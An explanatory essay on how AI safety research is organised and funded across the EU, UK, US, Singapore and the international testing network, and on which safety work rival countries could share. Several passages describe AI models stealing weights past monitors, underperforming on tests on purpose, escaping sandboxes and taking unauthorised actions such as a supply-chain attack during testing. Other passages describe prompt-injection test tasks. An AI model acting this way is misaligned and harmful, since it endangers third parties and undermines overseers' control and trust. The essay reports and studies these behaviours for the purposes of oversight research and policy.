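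Child safety is another example. Casper and Mindermann call the science there comparatively mature and say the main obstacles are standardisation, adoption, and safeguards that people can easily remove. Making safeguards harder to remove is still a research problem for open-weight models, but standardisation and adoption are not research problems. A law could require companies to filter abuse material out of their training data without writing into law any findings that scientists expect to overturn.

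This suggests that a specific duty is reasonable when a method works but companies neglect it, since the duty does little harm even if the method later improves. When nobody has a good method, as with thresholds, it is more sensible to make companies disclose what they did and why, and to expect poor reasons for some time. The Code requires a good deal of disclosure but imposes fewer specific duties. For example, it lists running a monitor as only one possible safeguard.

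In October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies published ten practices for incidents in which agents act without instruction during training or evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices call on developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work, and notify the government. Most of this needs no scientific advance, but it is all voluntary, so a developer under time pressure can skip it.

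Someone also has to be able to check that companies meet their duties. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the AI Office has help from a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) adds that the Commission is building secure environments where it can test models itself. But for now, the Commission depends heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Stuart Russell, other researchers and several campaign groups point out that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found.

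## How government institutes and research strategies divide the work

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, already has much of the testing capacity that Russell and his fellow signatories want the EU to build. AISI is not a regulator and cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. Its job is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and it divides its work to serve that purpose.

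AISI's resources also limit what it can take on. Its *About* page lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. This is a lot for a government research team but very little compared with the resources of the companies whose models it tests.

### The UK institute's research agenda

AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, explains how the institute chooses its subjects. It favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced AI makes much worse, and solutions that a government research body is best placed to deliver. The resulting agenda has 11 parts:

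| Group | Part | Main question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk domains | Cyber misuse | How much can AI help people attack computer systems? |
| Risk domains | Dual-use science | How could people misuse AI that is very good at science? |
| Risk domains | Criminal misuse | Which crimes does AI make easier than an internet search does? |
| Risk domains | Autonomous systems | Can AI systems escape human control, and do they tend to try? |
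| Risk domains | Societal resilience | What goes wrong as AI spreads through the economy and public services? |
| Risk domains | Human influence | How well can AI persuade, deceive or manipulate people? |
| Measurement | Science of evaluations | How accurate are the test results? |
| Measurement | Capabilities post-training | What is the best performance testers can get from a model? |
| Solutions | Safeguard analysis | How well do safeguards prevent misuse? |
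| Solutions | Control | How can people stay safe if a model tries to get around its safeguards? |
| Solutions | Alignment | How can developers build systems that don't try to cause harm? |

Eight of the 11 parts are mainly about understanding and measuring risk, which is only one of the four areas in the Singapore Consensus. The domain teams also study countermeasures, but the emphasis on measuring risk suits an institute that exists largely to inform officials. Dividing the tests by domain gives each department a result it can use. For example, AISI reported in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 that models had begun to complete cyber tasks that normally require over ten years of experience, while in 2023 they could complete only tasks that require less than a year.

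The separate measurement teams avoid some of the repetition in lists of risks. A better way to get a model to perform at its best helps with testing both hacking and biology, so one team can develop it for everyone.

Two of the headings mean something different here than in the Consensus. The Consensus uses "societal resilience" for the ability to withstand harm, whereas the British agenda uses it first for a set of risks to monitor, such as overreliance on AI or markets made unstable by many interacting AI agents. The team plans to turn to mitigations later, once it understands the risks. The agenda uses "control" only in its narrower sense of staying safe when a model may be working against its safeguards. A funder who totalled different countries' spending on "control" would therefore be combining different kinds of work.

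The public agenda also gives no details about dual-use science. AISI says its work is too sensitive for it to publish its full methods and objectives. This is a sensible precaution with biological weapons, but it means that outside researchers cannot use the agenda to identify biological questions that nobody is working on.

### What a domain team measures

The criminal misuse team's first tests show how narrow a single measurement can be. The team and its government partners wrote requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from an employer without getting caught. The team reworded and repeated these requests to produce a large set, gave them to several models, and had another model grade each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal.

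This measures a model's willingness to help but does not show whether the help would make a criminal more successful. A detailed answer about embezzlement might contain nothing that a search engine couldn't find. AISI acknowledges that the tests covered only compliance, in single text replies, and plans studies comparing AI's help with what people can find on the internet. Those studies would come closer to what the Home Office and the police need to know, though the biology trial by Hong and colleagues suggests they will be slow and may not give a clear answer.

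### One theft, several teams

The teams' work fits together better than it appears to in the table. For example, an AI company might use an agent to write its internal software and worry that the agent will copy the company's most valuable model to an outside computer.

The cyber misuse team would want to know whether the agent is skilled enough to break into the company's servers. The autonomous systems team has built a test of a quieter method, in which a model has to smuggle out another model's weights while completing a legitimate task, without a monitoring model noticing. The test is part of a benchmark of 50 tasks related to self-replication.

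If the agent fails such a test, the testers have to consider whether it failed on purpose. The agenda distinguishes three ways a model could hide what it would do. It might misbehave so rarely that a small test misses it, wait until a date when the pre-release tests should be over, or recognise the test and deliberately perform badly. Each needs a different check. For instance, running more tests helps catch rare misbehaviour, but not a model that is waiting for a date.

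The control team starts from the assumption that the agent may try to steal the model. Its ControlArena software imitates the code and infrastructure of an AI company, so that researchers can set an agent a legitimate task, give it a second, hidden task such as stealing the weights, and see whether the monitors catch it. The team has also sketched a safety case for letting an agent work inside a company, which depends on three claims:

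- The testers got the best out of the model when they had it try to steal data.
- The safeguards work at least as well in real use as they did in the tests.
- The developer is cautious when it uses the test results to predict the chance of a real theft.

The second claim depends on the company's conduct as well as on the model, which makes it easy to overlook. OpenAI's monitoring was not running when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, though it might have looked good in tests.

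The alignment team looks for ways to build an agent that would not attempt the theft, which would make all of this less necessary. It started with honesty because a deceptive system could hide whatever the other teams need to know. One of its methods is the asymptotic guarantee, a proof that if a process such as training has converged (settled on a stable result), some claim about the system must be true. The team then looks for separate evidence that training converges.

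This is less ambitious than the guaranteed safe AI proposal because it does not require a mathematical model of the whole world, but the condition is hard to meet. Training might never converge if the model does not explore enough possible behaviours to find the best one, and AISI lists this as an open problem. Even an honest system could be wrong, so the guarantee would not remove the need for the other teams.

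### When testing becomes a source of risk

None of the 11 parts is about containing the models under test. Containment soon became a subject of its own. AISI's *Blog* lists a March 2026 benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. A month later, the institute reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had worked out which organisation was testing it, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed some of the institute's research activities.

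The institute then disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it published an investigation into why the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). By then the institute had changed the security of its test environment and said more work remained.

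AISI has also changed its organisation. It has advertised for a new team on risk models and mitigations for AI agents, because risk models are far less developed for agents than for hacking or for chemistry and biology. The recruitment notice *Expression of Interest* describes a Red Team with three sub-teams. The Alignment sub-team looks for misalignment in existing AI models, whereas the alignment work in the 2025 agenda aims to prevent it.

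AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks are now emerging earlier, while companies are still developing a model. The institute wants to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards, without imposing requirements. That is probably the only realistic position for a body that depends on companies' cooperation, but it means developers can ignore the advice, as they can the American practices for incidents during training.

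### What the institute pays others to do

AISI's grants divide the work differently from its own research. Its *Grants* page describes two programmes. The Systemic Safety Grants went to 20 projects on risks to hospitals, financial markets and other systems that society depends on. The Challenge Fund, worth £5 million according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, offers grants across four priorities, which Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. The third and largest programme is the Alignment Project, a global fund launched in 2025, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

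| Programme | Total | Size of each grant | Subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systemic Safety Grants | Up to £4 million | Up to £200,000 | Societal resilience |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | Safeguards, control, alignment, societal resilience |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | Alignment and control |

Testing models for dangerous abilities dominates the institute's own agenda but is not a priority of any of these programmes, probably because such tests need early access to models and sometimes secret information about threats. Universities rarely have these, but a mathematician can work on alignment theory without them. The institute has occasionally paid outsiders for tests, for example through a bounty for new evaluations in November 2024, but it mostly does its own testing and funds outside research on solutions.

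The Alignment Project began with about £15 million and grew as more funders joined. Its funders now include the Canadian and Australian governments, several charities, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. It supports over 60 projects, with an average grant of roughly £450,000. Together, the grants equal about 40% of the institute's annual funding, though much of the money comes from other funders.

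Despite its name, the project covers more than what the institute calls alignment. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt them. In its agenda, the institute calls the first goal control.

The project then divides its questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and tells applicants to go straight to their own field. The forum post *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* mentions information theory, game theory and cognitive science, and calls the agenda surprisingly theoretical and broad. No other framework discussed so far divides the work like this. The division helps recruit people who have never worked on AI, because a game theorist can recognise a problem about two debating players without knowing what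 scalable oversight is. But it also makes it hard to see what remains unsolved, since several disciplines may be working on parts of the same problem.

Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so about one in 13 received money. The funded work includes "Scientist AI", the proposed guardrail that has no goals of its own. Bengio leads that work and sits on the funding project's advisory board, so the grant is not independent evidence that the approach is promising.

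Contributions from AI companies raise a similar difficulty, because the companies have a commercial interest in models that follow instructions. But they have less reason to pay for abstract theory that may take years to affect a product, so the theoretical part of the programme is probably a good use of public money.

Continuity of funding is a bigger weakness. The institute had expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, but now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year. It still plans further academic grants, but researchers who moved into alignment from another field cannot count on a second grant when the first runs out.

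### Where the rest of the British money goes

In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute to test new systems and develop technical standards. This would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60% if spread over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in one.

The same package gives more money to other bodies whose work the Singapore Consensus would mostly place under societal resilience:

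- £165 million for biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure
- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" that will use AI agents to defend computer systems

Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. This brings the total to £335 million, nearly three times the increase for AISI.

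The comparison is rough because the sums may cover different periods, and Britain would need some of these defences even without AI. But the government has given much of the resilience work to other organisations, so anyone who looked only at the institute's agenda would wrongly conclude that Britain focuses mainly on testing and gives resilience little attention.

More money also can't buy access to models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* explains that the institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements. In September 2026, press reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the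 institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all.

Losing that access would affect some parts of the agenda more than others. The alignment team could continue with theory and open-weight models. The domain teams could still test models after release, but their warnings would come too late to influence the release decision.

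### What the American plan asks for

*America's AI Action Plan*, the US strategy from July 2025, assigns work to many agencies, including the government's own testing centre. It has separate headings for "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" and for an "AI Evaluations Ecosystem". These come between a section on the science of AI and one on getting the government to adopt it faster. The placement fits their purpose, since the plan treats research on understanding and controlling AI as a way to make the technology reliable enough to use, above all in defence.

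The summary *AI Action Plan* describes a programme on interpretability, control systems and robustness to attacks, which DARPA, the research agency of the US military, is to launch with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart to AISI. Under the plan, the same subjects should also have priority in the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which guides what federal agencies fund. LawAI, a research organisation, expects these actions to help with the security of frontier AI as well.

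A military sponsor will probably influence which results the research produces. An officer who wants to know why a system identified a vehicle as a tank needs interpretability research, and much of what researchers learn from it could also apply to chatbots. That officer has less reason to pay for research on chatbots that flatter lonely users, or on how people might agree about whose values a system should follow.

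Under the plan, CAISI and its parent agency, NIST, would support evaluations by writing guidelines for federal agencies that test their own AI systems, developing the science of measurement, and bringing agencies and researchers together at least twice a year. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation would invest in testbeds for sectors such as farming, transport and health care. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* adds that the government would examine frontier models for national security risks.

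A testbed in a hospital can show whether a system reads scans accurately, but not whether a frontier model makes it easier to build a weapon. ARI's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* compares the proposed ecosystem to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. The comparison is too generous, because a drug company cannot sell a new medicine without approval, while guidelines and testbeds give nobody a similar power to keep an AI system off the market.

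The plan recommends actions without setting aside money for them, which is its main weakness as a guide to research. It shows which agency is responsible for interpretability but not whether that agency will spend $5 million or $500 million on it.

### The tasks of the American centre

CAISI has a narrower brief than its British counterpart. When the Commerce Department reorganised CAISI in June 2025, it asked the centre to develop voluntary security standards and guidelines, and to make voluntary agreements with developers so that it could test their models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The department also asked it to assess foreign AI systems, including whether they contain backdoors or spread foreign influence, and to defend American companies against burdensome regulation abroad.

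The British agenda has no equivalent of the last two tasks, which come from an agency whose purpose is to promote American industry. The American list has nothing that clearly corresponds to the British work on emotional attachment to chatbots or on the theory of alignment. DARPA or the National Science Foundation might fund some of that theory, so its absence from CAISI's list does not mean that the government neglects it.

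The centre has begun to carry out the Action Plan. It helped write the ten practices for incidents during training and evaluation, which ExecutiveGov links to the plan's recommendation on incident response. The practices cover five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. The centre also drew on its experience of testing frontier models securely. As in Britain, testers found they needed rules for the tests themselves.

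### Singapore's institute and the Consensus

Singapore's AI Safety Institute is based at Nanyang Technological University's Digital Trust Centre. It has had four work areas since its creation in 2024: testing and evaluation; the safe design, development and deployment of models; content assurance; and governance and policy. Content assurance means establishing where digital content came from and whether anyone has altered it.

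The first two correspond fairly closely to risk assessment and development in the Singapore Consensus. The lists differ after that. Content assurance is a work area for the institute but one topic within societal resilience in the Consensus. The institute has no separate area for control, and it studies policy, which the Consensus excludes.

The difference is reasonable because the Consensus lists what researchers around the world should do, while a small country's institute has to choose work where it can have an effect. Tools for detecting faked content are useful to Singapore's own regulators and do not require access to a frontier model's internals. Hosting the Consensus does not commit Singapore to funding everything in it, so the four areas are not a description of Singapore's own programme.

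Other countries' programmes vary at least as much. Canada's institute divides its research partly by who chooses the projects. One stream supports academics' proposals through CIFAR, a research organisation, and the other consists of projects directed by the government. India's national AI mission grouped its early projects by technique or problem, such as machine unlearning, bias reduction and algorithm auditing tools. Bias is therefore a main subject in India's programme, whereas the British institute dropped it as a focus when it changed its name.

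### What the new names changed

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A few months later, the US administration also dropped "safety" from its institute's name, changing it from the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* recounts that the renaming followed a summit in Paris where Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety".

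The British institute's blog goes back to February 2024, which makes it the easiest institute to check for whether the work changed as much as the name. The table compares what it published before and after the name change.

| Subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking, chemistry and biology | Tests of leading models (May 2024) | Tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 (2026) |
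| Safeguards | Principles for testing them (February 2025) | An automated attack on the best-defended systems (February 2026) |
| Loss of control | Plans for safety cases (August 2024) | Tests for sabotage of safety research (April 2026) |
| Influence on people | Whether people want human-like AI (September 2024) | Persuasion (December 2025) and flattery (April 2026) |
| Effects on society | Grants for systemic safety (October 2024) | AI and productivity at work (February 2026) |
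| Crime in general | No post | Future crimes (2025) and fraud (2026) |
| Funding for alignment | No post | The Alignment Project's first 60 grants (February 2026) |

Work continued on every subject on the earlier list. Some of the later work, such as studies of productivity and of whether chatbots misinform voters, has little to do with security in the usual sense. Research on loss of control, which people associate more with "safety" than with "security", grew considerably. Within a month of the renaming, AISI was recruiting for control and alignment teams to work on it.

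The new name also described priorities the institute already had. In October 2024, when it still had "safety" in its name, AISI argued that state-backed testers had special expertise in national security risks. According to the UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants*, the institute had until then focused on how people could misuse AI models and how models could cause harm by accident.

Two changes do match what the government announced. Crime became a research domain, with help from the Home Office, and bias disappeared from the programme. Little research on bias was lost, because the institute had reported only some early tests for it, in February 2024, and none of its 25 posts from before the renaming mentions the subject in its title. The change matters more to anyone who expected the institute to study bias later.

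Published posts do not show how many people work on each subject, and the institute keeps some of its work secret. The posts are still better evidence of its research than its name, which suggests much less research on alignment and on people's relationships with chatbots than the institute does.

In the United States the change of purpose was probably more substantial. In late 2024 the American institute joined its British counterpart in testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In July 2026 the two bodies published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and concluded that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. Officials can use such a comparison to judge risk, but also to see who is ahead, which fits the centre's new task of assessing foreign systems.

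The older kind of work continued, however. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic kept working voluntarily with both governments' testers on their safeguards in 2025. The research in the Action Plan also looks similar to the earlier work although, as Steptoe notes, the plan never uses the phrase "AI safety". Measuring American effort by searching for that phrase would therefore miss the DARPA programme on interpretability and control.

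By October 2026 the centre had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, following the order telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, agencies do not have to change older documents, so tracing the centre's work since 2024 now requires searching under three names.

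The institutes' international network has also dropped "safety" from its name. The former International Network of AI Safety Institutes is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In this case the new name is more informative than the old one, because the members disagree on whether to study bias, crime or the theory of alignment, but all need to know whether a test result is accurate. The network's first joint guidance, completed in July 2026, is about how to evaluate AI systems.

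## Which safety research rival countries can share

Every member of the international testing network needs accurate test results, and none of them loses much by telling the others how to get them. Casper and Mindermann call such research or information an area of mutual interest, because competing companies or countries risk little by sharing it. Most of the network's members are on friendly terms, but the idea matters more between the United States and China, where it is also harder to apply.

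The argument for sharing is that harm from AI crosses borders and some safety results give little competitive advantage, so rivals gain by sharing those results.

The claim that AI harms cross borders is sound for the worst harms, since an engineered virus or an open-weight model could spread from any country to any other. Casper and Mindermann add that a few prominent incidents in one place could make people everywhere uneasy about the technology. They also say that no organisation or country benefits from AI incidents, which is too strong. A company may win customers when a competitor's chatbot harms someone, and a government may be pleased when a rival's military system fails.

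Sharing also helps only if the recipient uses what it gets. Suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a serious incident at a rival's company from 2% to 1%. If half of such incidents spread abroad and each of those costs the sharing country $10 billion, the safeguard would save that country $50 million a year on average (1% × 50% × $10 billion). Sharing is then worthwhile if it gives away less than $50 million of advantage a year. If there is only a 20% chance that the rival will use the safeguard, the expected saving falls to $10 million a year. The lower figure may be more realistic, since developers often neglect methods they already know.

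### The comparison with aircraft makers

Casper and Mindermann compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete fiercely for customers but have worked together for years on safety information and standards. The comparison also fits the point about public unease, since a crash can frighten passengers whichever company built the plane.

The comparison with aviation is less helpful for rival governments. Boeing and Airbus come from allied countries, and they answer to regulators that can ground their planes. An engineer who learns why a competitor's wing cracked can't use the knowledge to attack anyone. But a general-purpose model can be both a commercial product and a military tool, so a country that explains how to test one may be helping an opponent's armed forces.

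The Cold War provides a closer comparison. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes how the United States shared the basic design of permissive action links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. These devices prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

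Some AI safeguards resemble those devices because they are separate from the model. A country could explain how it filters a chatbot's answers without explaining how it trained the chatbot. Other safety methods are part of the training, so they are harder to share without revealing something about how to build a good model.

### How risky different kinds of cooperation are

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance the most capable AI everywhere, including its dangerous abilities. It could help the rival catch up. It could expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid, which researchers need to know to estimate the risk of a cyberattack. It could also give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

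They then rate four kinds of technical work:

| Kind of work | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
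| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification mechanisms here are ways to check a claim about an AI system or the resources behind it, such as how much computing power a company used for training. They include ways to check whether a country is keeping to a treaty, as well as whether a system meets its specification. Protocols are written procedures and standards, and infrastructure is shared computers and software for safety research.

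Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification mechanisms and protocols are the most suitable for cooperation. Each side can limit the checks to facts that both sides know in advance it will disclose. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. A rival might still build a secret way to fake compliance into the verification tools. Developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws would make this harder.

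Protocols are safe to share mainly because they codify existing knowledge, so a country that already has that knowledge learns nothing new from them. Bucknall and colleagues rated only the risks and left the benefits for later research, so the table cannot show which kind of cooperation is most worthwhile. A shared test for biological weapons knowledge might carry more risk than a shared definition of "incident" and still be a better use of diplomats' time.

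The ratings are also the judgements of 22 researchers, and nobody has measured these risks. The ratings cover only a small part of development, with no separate ratings for interpretability or alignment training.

In the Consensus, Casper and Mindermann cite the analysis by Bucknall and colleagues when they recommend cooperation on verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues favour cooperation on the first two but consider evaluations more challenging, though they don't advise against trying. Mindermann and Bengio helped write both documents, so the Consensus is not independent support for the analysis.

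### What rivals could share

Casper and Mindermann identify risk thresholds as an area of mutual interest, and say their examples are not exhaustive. They also call for shared filters for training data, shared reports of serious incidents, and hardware that lets companies or governments prove they are keeping a commitment. Protocols that let AI agents identify themselves are another candidate, because an agent built in one country will often use websites in another.

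| What rivals could share | Why they might lose little | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk thresholds | A threshold gives no instructions for building a model | Countries that test differently will apply the same threshold differently |
| Filters for training data | A filter removes dangerous knowledge instead of adding it | Someone could use the filter to collect the material |
| Incident reports | A government can describe the harm without describing the model | A detailed report could reveal a flaw that nobody has fixed |
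| Hardware attestation | A company can prove what it is running without revealing how it works | Joint development could expose details of chips and data centres |
| Protocols for agents | Websites in both countries need to know who is responsible for an agent | A country could promote a standard that favours its own companies |

The last problem has some precedent. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has used international telecommunications standards, which Chinese companies had largely promoted, to impose requirements on foreign companies. They consider this an exception and say that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

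### An easy case: filters for child abuse material

Filters that remove child sexual abuse material from training data pass most of the tests easily. No country gains a military or commercial advantage from a model that can produce such images, and a filter doesn't make a model better at anything else. The methods are also fairly mature, so rivals would mostly share what each could build alone. They would gain from a common standard because an open-weight model released in any country can be misused everywhere.

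Even this case needs some care. Possessing the images is illegal in many countries, so developers would have to share a trained filter or a list of digital fingerprints instead. An offender could use a filter to find the images, which is a reason to give it only to vetted organisations. A company that received a filter from a rival country would also want to test that it did not secretly remove other material, such as political criticism.

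Filters for dangerous biology are harder to share, although they work in much the same way. A filter that recognises documents about making viruses could help a weapons programme sort through millions of papers, or help attackers find data to retrain a model whose training data was filtered. Countries could instead share evidence of how well filtering works and keep the exact search terms secret.

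### A hard case: getting a model to show its worst

Testers use elicitation to find out what a model can do at its best. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. Developers now include this instruction in the standing prompts of some reasoning models, so a method of testing for dangerous abilities has also made products more capable. Sharing a newer method could give a rival the same benefit. A weapons programme could also use a precise test of a dangerous ability to check whether it was making progress.

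Keeping these methods secret also has a downside, because an agreed safety threshold does little if countries don't share the methods needed to apply it. Suppose two countries agree that a model needs extra safeguards if it scores 60% on a hacking test. Testers in one country get a score of 45% from a model, while testers in the other get 65% from the same model because they know a better way to prompt it. If the developer is in the first country, it may release the model as open weights without the safeguards, and both countries will then have to deal with the attacks.

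Rivals could reduce this problem without sharing their best methods. They could tell each other how many attempts they allowed, which kinds of tools they gave the model and how long they spent, so that each could judge how thorough the other's tests were. They could also compare methods on harmless abilities. Bucknall and colleagues think that research on the theory of evaluation is less likely to expose secrets, and they point to early demonstrations of secure environments that keep test data private. All of these options leave the country with the weaker method at a disadvantage, so a government that discovers a serious danger may have to decide case by case whether to explain how it found it.

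### Whether safety research helps rivals compete

The same difficulty arises outside testing. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and makes it both safer and more useful. A government that wants to stay ahead could reasonably object that there is no clear line between sharing safety research and giving away its lead.

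One reply is that rivals can choose work where the line is clearer, such as standards and checks on facts that both sides already know. This is convincing, but limiting cooperation to such work excludes some of the newest and most valuable research. Another reply is that shared safety work adds very little to companies' already enormous effort on capabilities. That may be true of general testing software, but it's less reassuring for a new training method when the leading country is only months ahead.

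A third reply is that much of this research is already public. Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety researchers since 2017, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. A joint project on a published method gives away little beyond practical experience. The objection therefore applies mainly to unpublished methods, details of real systems, and access to models or computers.

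Worries about exposing secrets are sometimes more persuasive than worries about advancing a rival's AI capabilities. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips may learn how its owner protects it, even if they learn nothing about training a model. Some proposed hardware would avoid part of this problem by working independently of the AI chips' design. Until engineers show that such hardware works and is hard to tamper with, governments have good reason to begin with standards.

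### What the international network has tested

The network's joint tests are the most developed example of governments sharing this kind of work, but its members mostly trust each other, and China is not one of them. The members confirmed the network's new name and its focus on measurement at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

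A pilot exercise in 2024 used testing software that Britain and Singapore had developed separately. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a later exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The network published the results of its third exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK institute led the one on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

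*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains the design in detail and lists participants from every member of the network except the United States.

The part on fraud and leaks used 79 tasks for each risk, most of them from public benchmarks, with ten fraud tasks that Kenya wrote for the exercise. The tasks tested agents in three kinds of situation:

- A user asks for something harmful, such as another person's chat history.
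- A user makes a harmless request, but a file that the agent reads contains hidden instructions to steal data or money.
- A user makes a harmless request that is easy to handle unsafely, such as posting a set of messages when one of them contains a password.

The participants translated the tasks from English into eight languages, including Telugu and Kiswahili, and gave them to two agents. One agent used a large closed model and the other a smaller open-weight model, but the report doesn't name either. Two other models judged what the agents did, and people then checked the judgements. If every task ran in all nine languages on both agents, the checkers had 2,844 records to read, which shows why governments would like to rely on AI judges. The participants assessed the judges mainly by how often they disagreed with the human checkers about whether an agent had passed. The developer of one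 judge claimed support only for English, so the exercise could also show what happens when testers use such a model in other languages.

Seah and colleagues say the exercise was mainly about how to test agents, and its practical lessons are probably more useful than a ranking of two unnamed models. There were few public tests for agents, so the team had to turn questions such as "how can I do this?" into instructions to do it. Some existing tests used a language model to imitate the agent's tools, but the results varied between runs, so the team wrote fixed tools by hand to compare languages fairly. Translating the tools was harder than translating the tasks, because programmers in different countries leave different parts of their code in English.

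The tools only simulated actions, so an agent could not send real money or post a real password. This made the tests less realistic but much safer. The trade-off was sensible given what agents have since done in other evaluations.

In the third kind of situation, an agent fails if it leaks the password, refuses the harmless request or can't work the tool. A low pass rate could therefore mean that the agent is dangerous, or only that it is overcautious or bad at using the tool. The annotators recorded the type of failure, so anyone using the results should check those records as well as the overall rate.

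South Korea and France also ran their own variations of the tests. Joint testing is useful even between countries that aren't rivals, because a single institute is unlikely to employ enough fluent speakers of every language. It also avoids most of the risks that Bucknall and colleagues describe, because testing for fraud and data leaks requires fewer secrets than testing for biological weapons. Its success so far is weak evidence that the United States and China could run joint tests on more sensitive subjects.

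### The dialogue between the United States and China

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November the two countries' presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Little more happened until May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one purpose was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors".

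Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Chinese and US officials discussed AI in September during trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry called the discussion the first dialogue on AI. During Xi's state visit later that month, the two countries agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent suggested discussing agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities.

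The incident channel is close to what Bucknall and colleagues recommend, since it depends mostly on agreed procedures, but it still needs a good deal of preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Existing American practices for reporting incidents that occur during training are voluntary, so Washington may not learn of one in time to warn Beijing.

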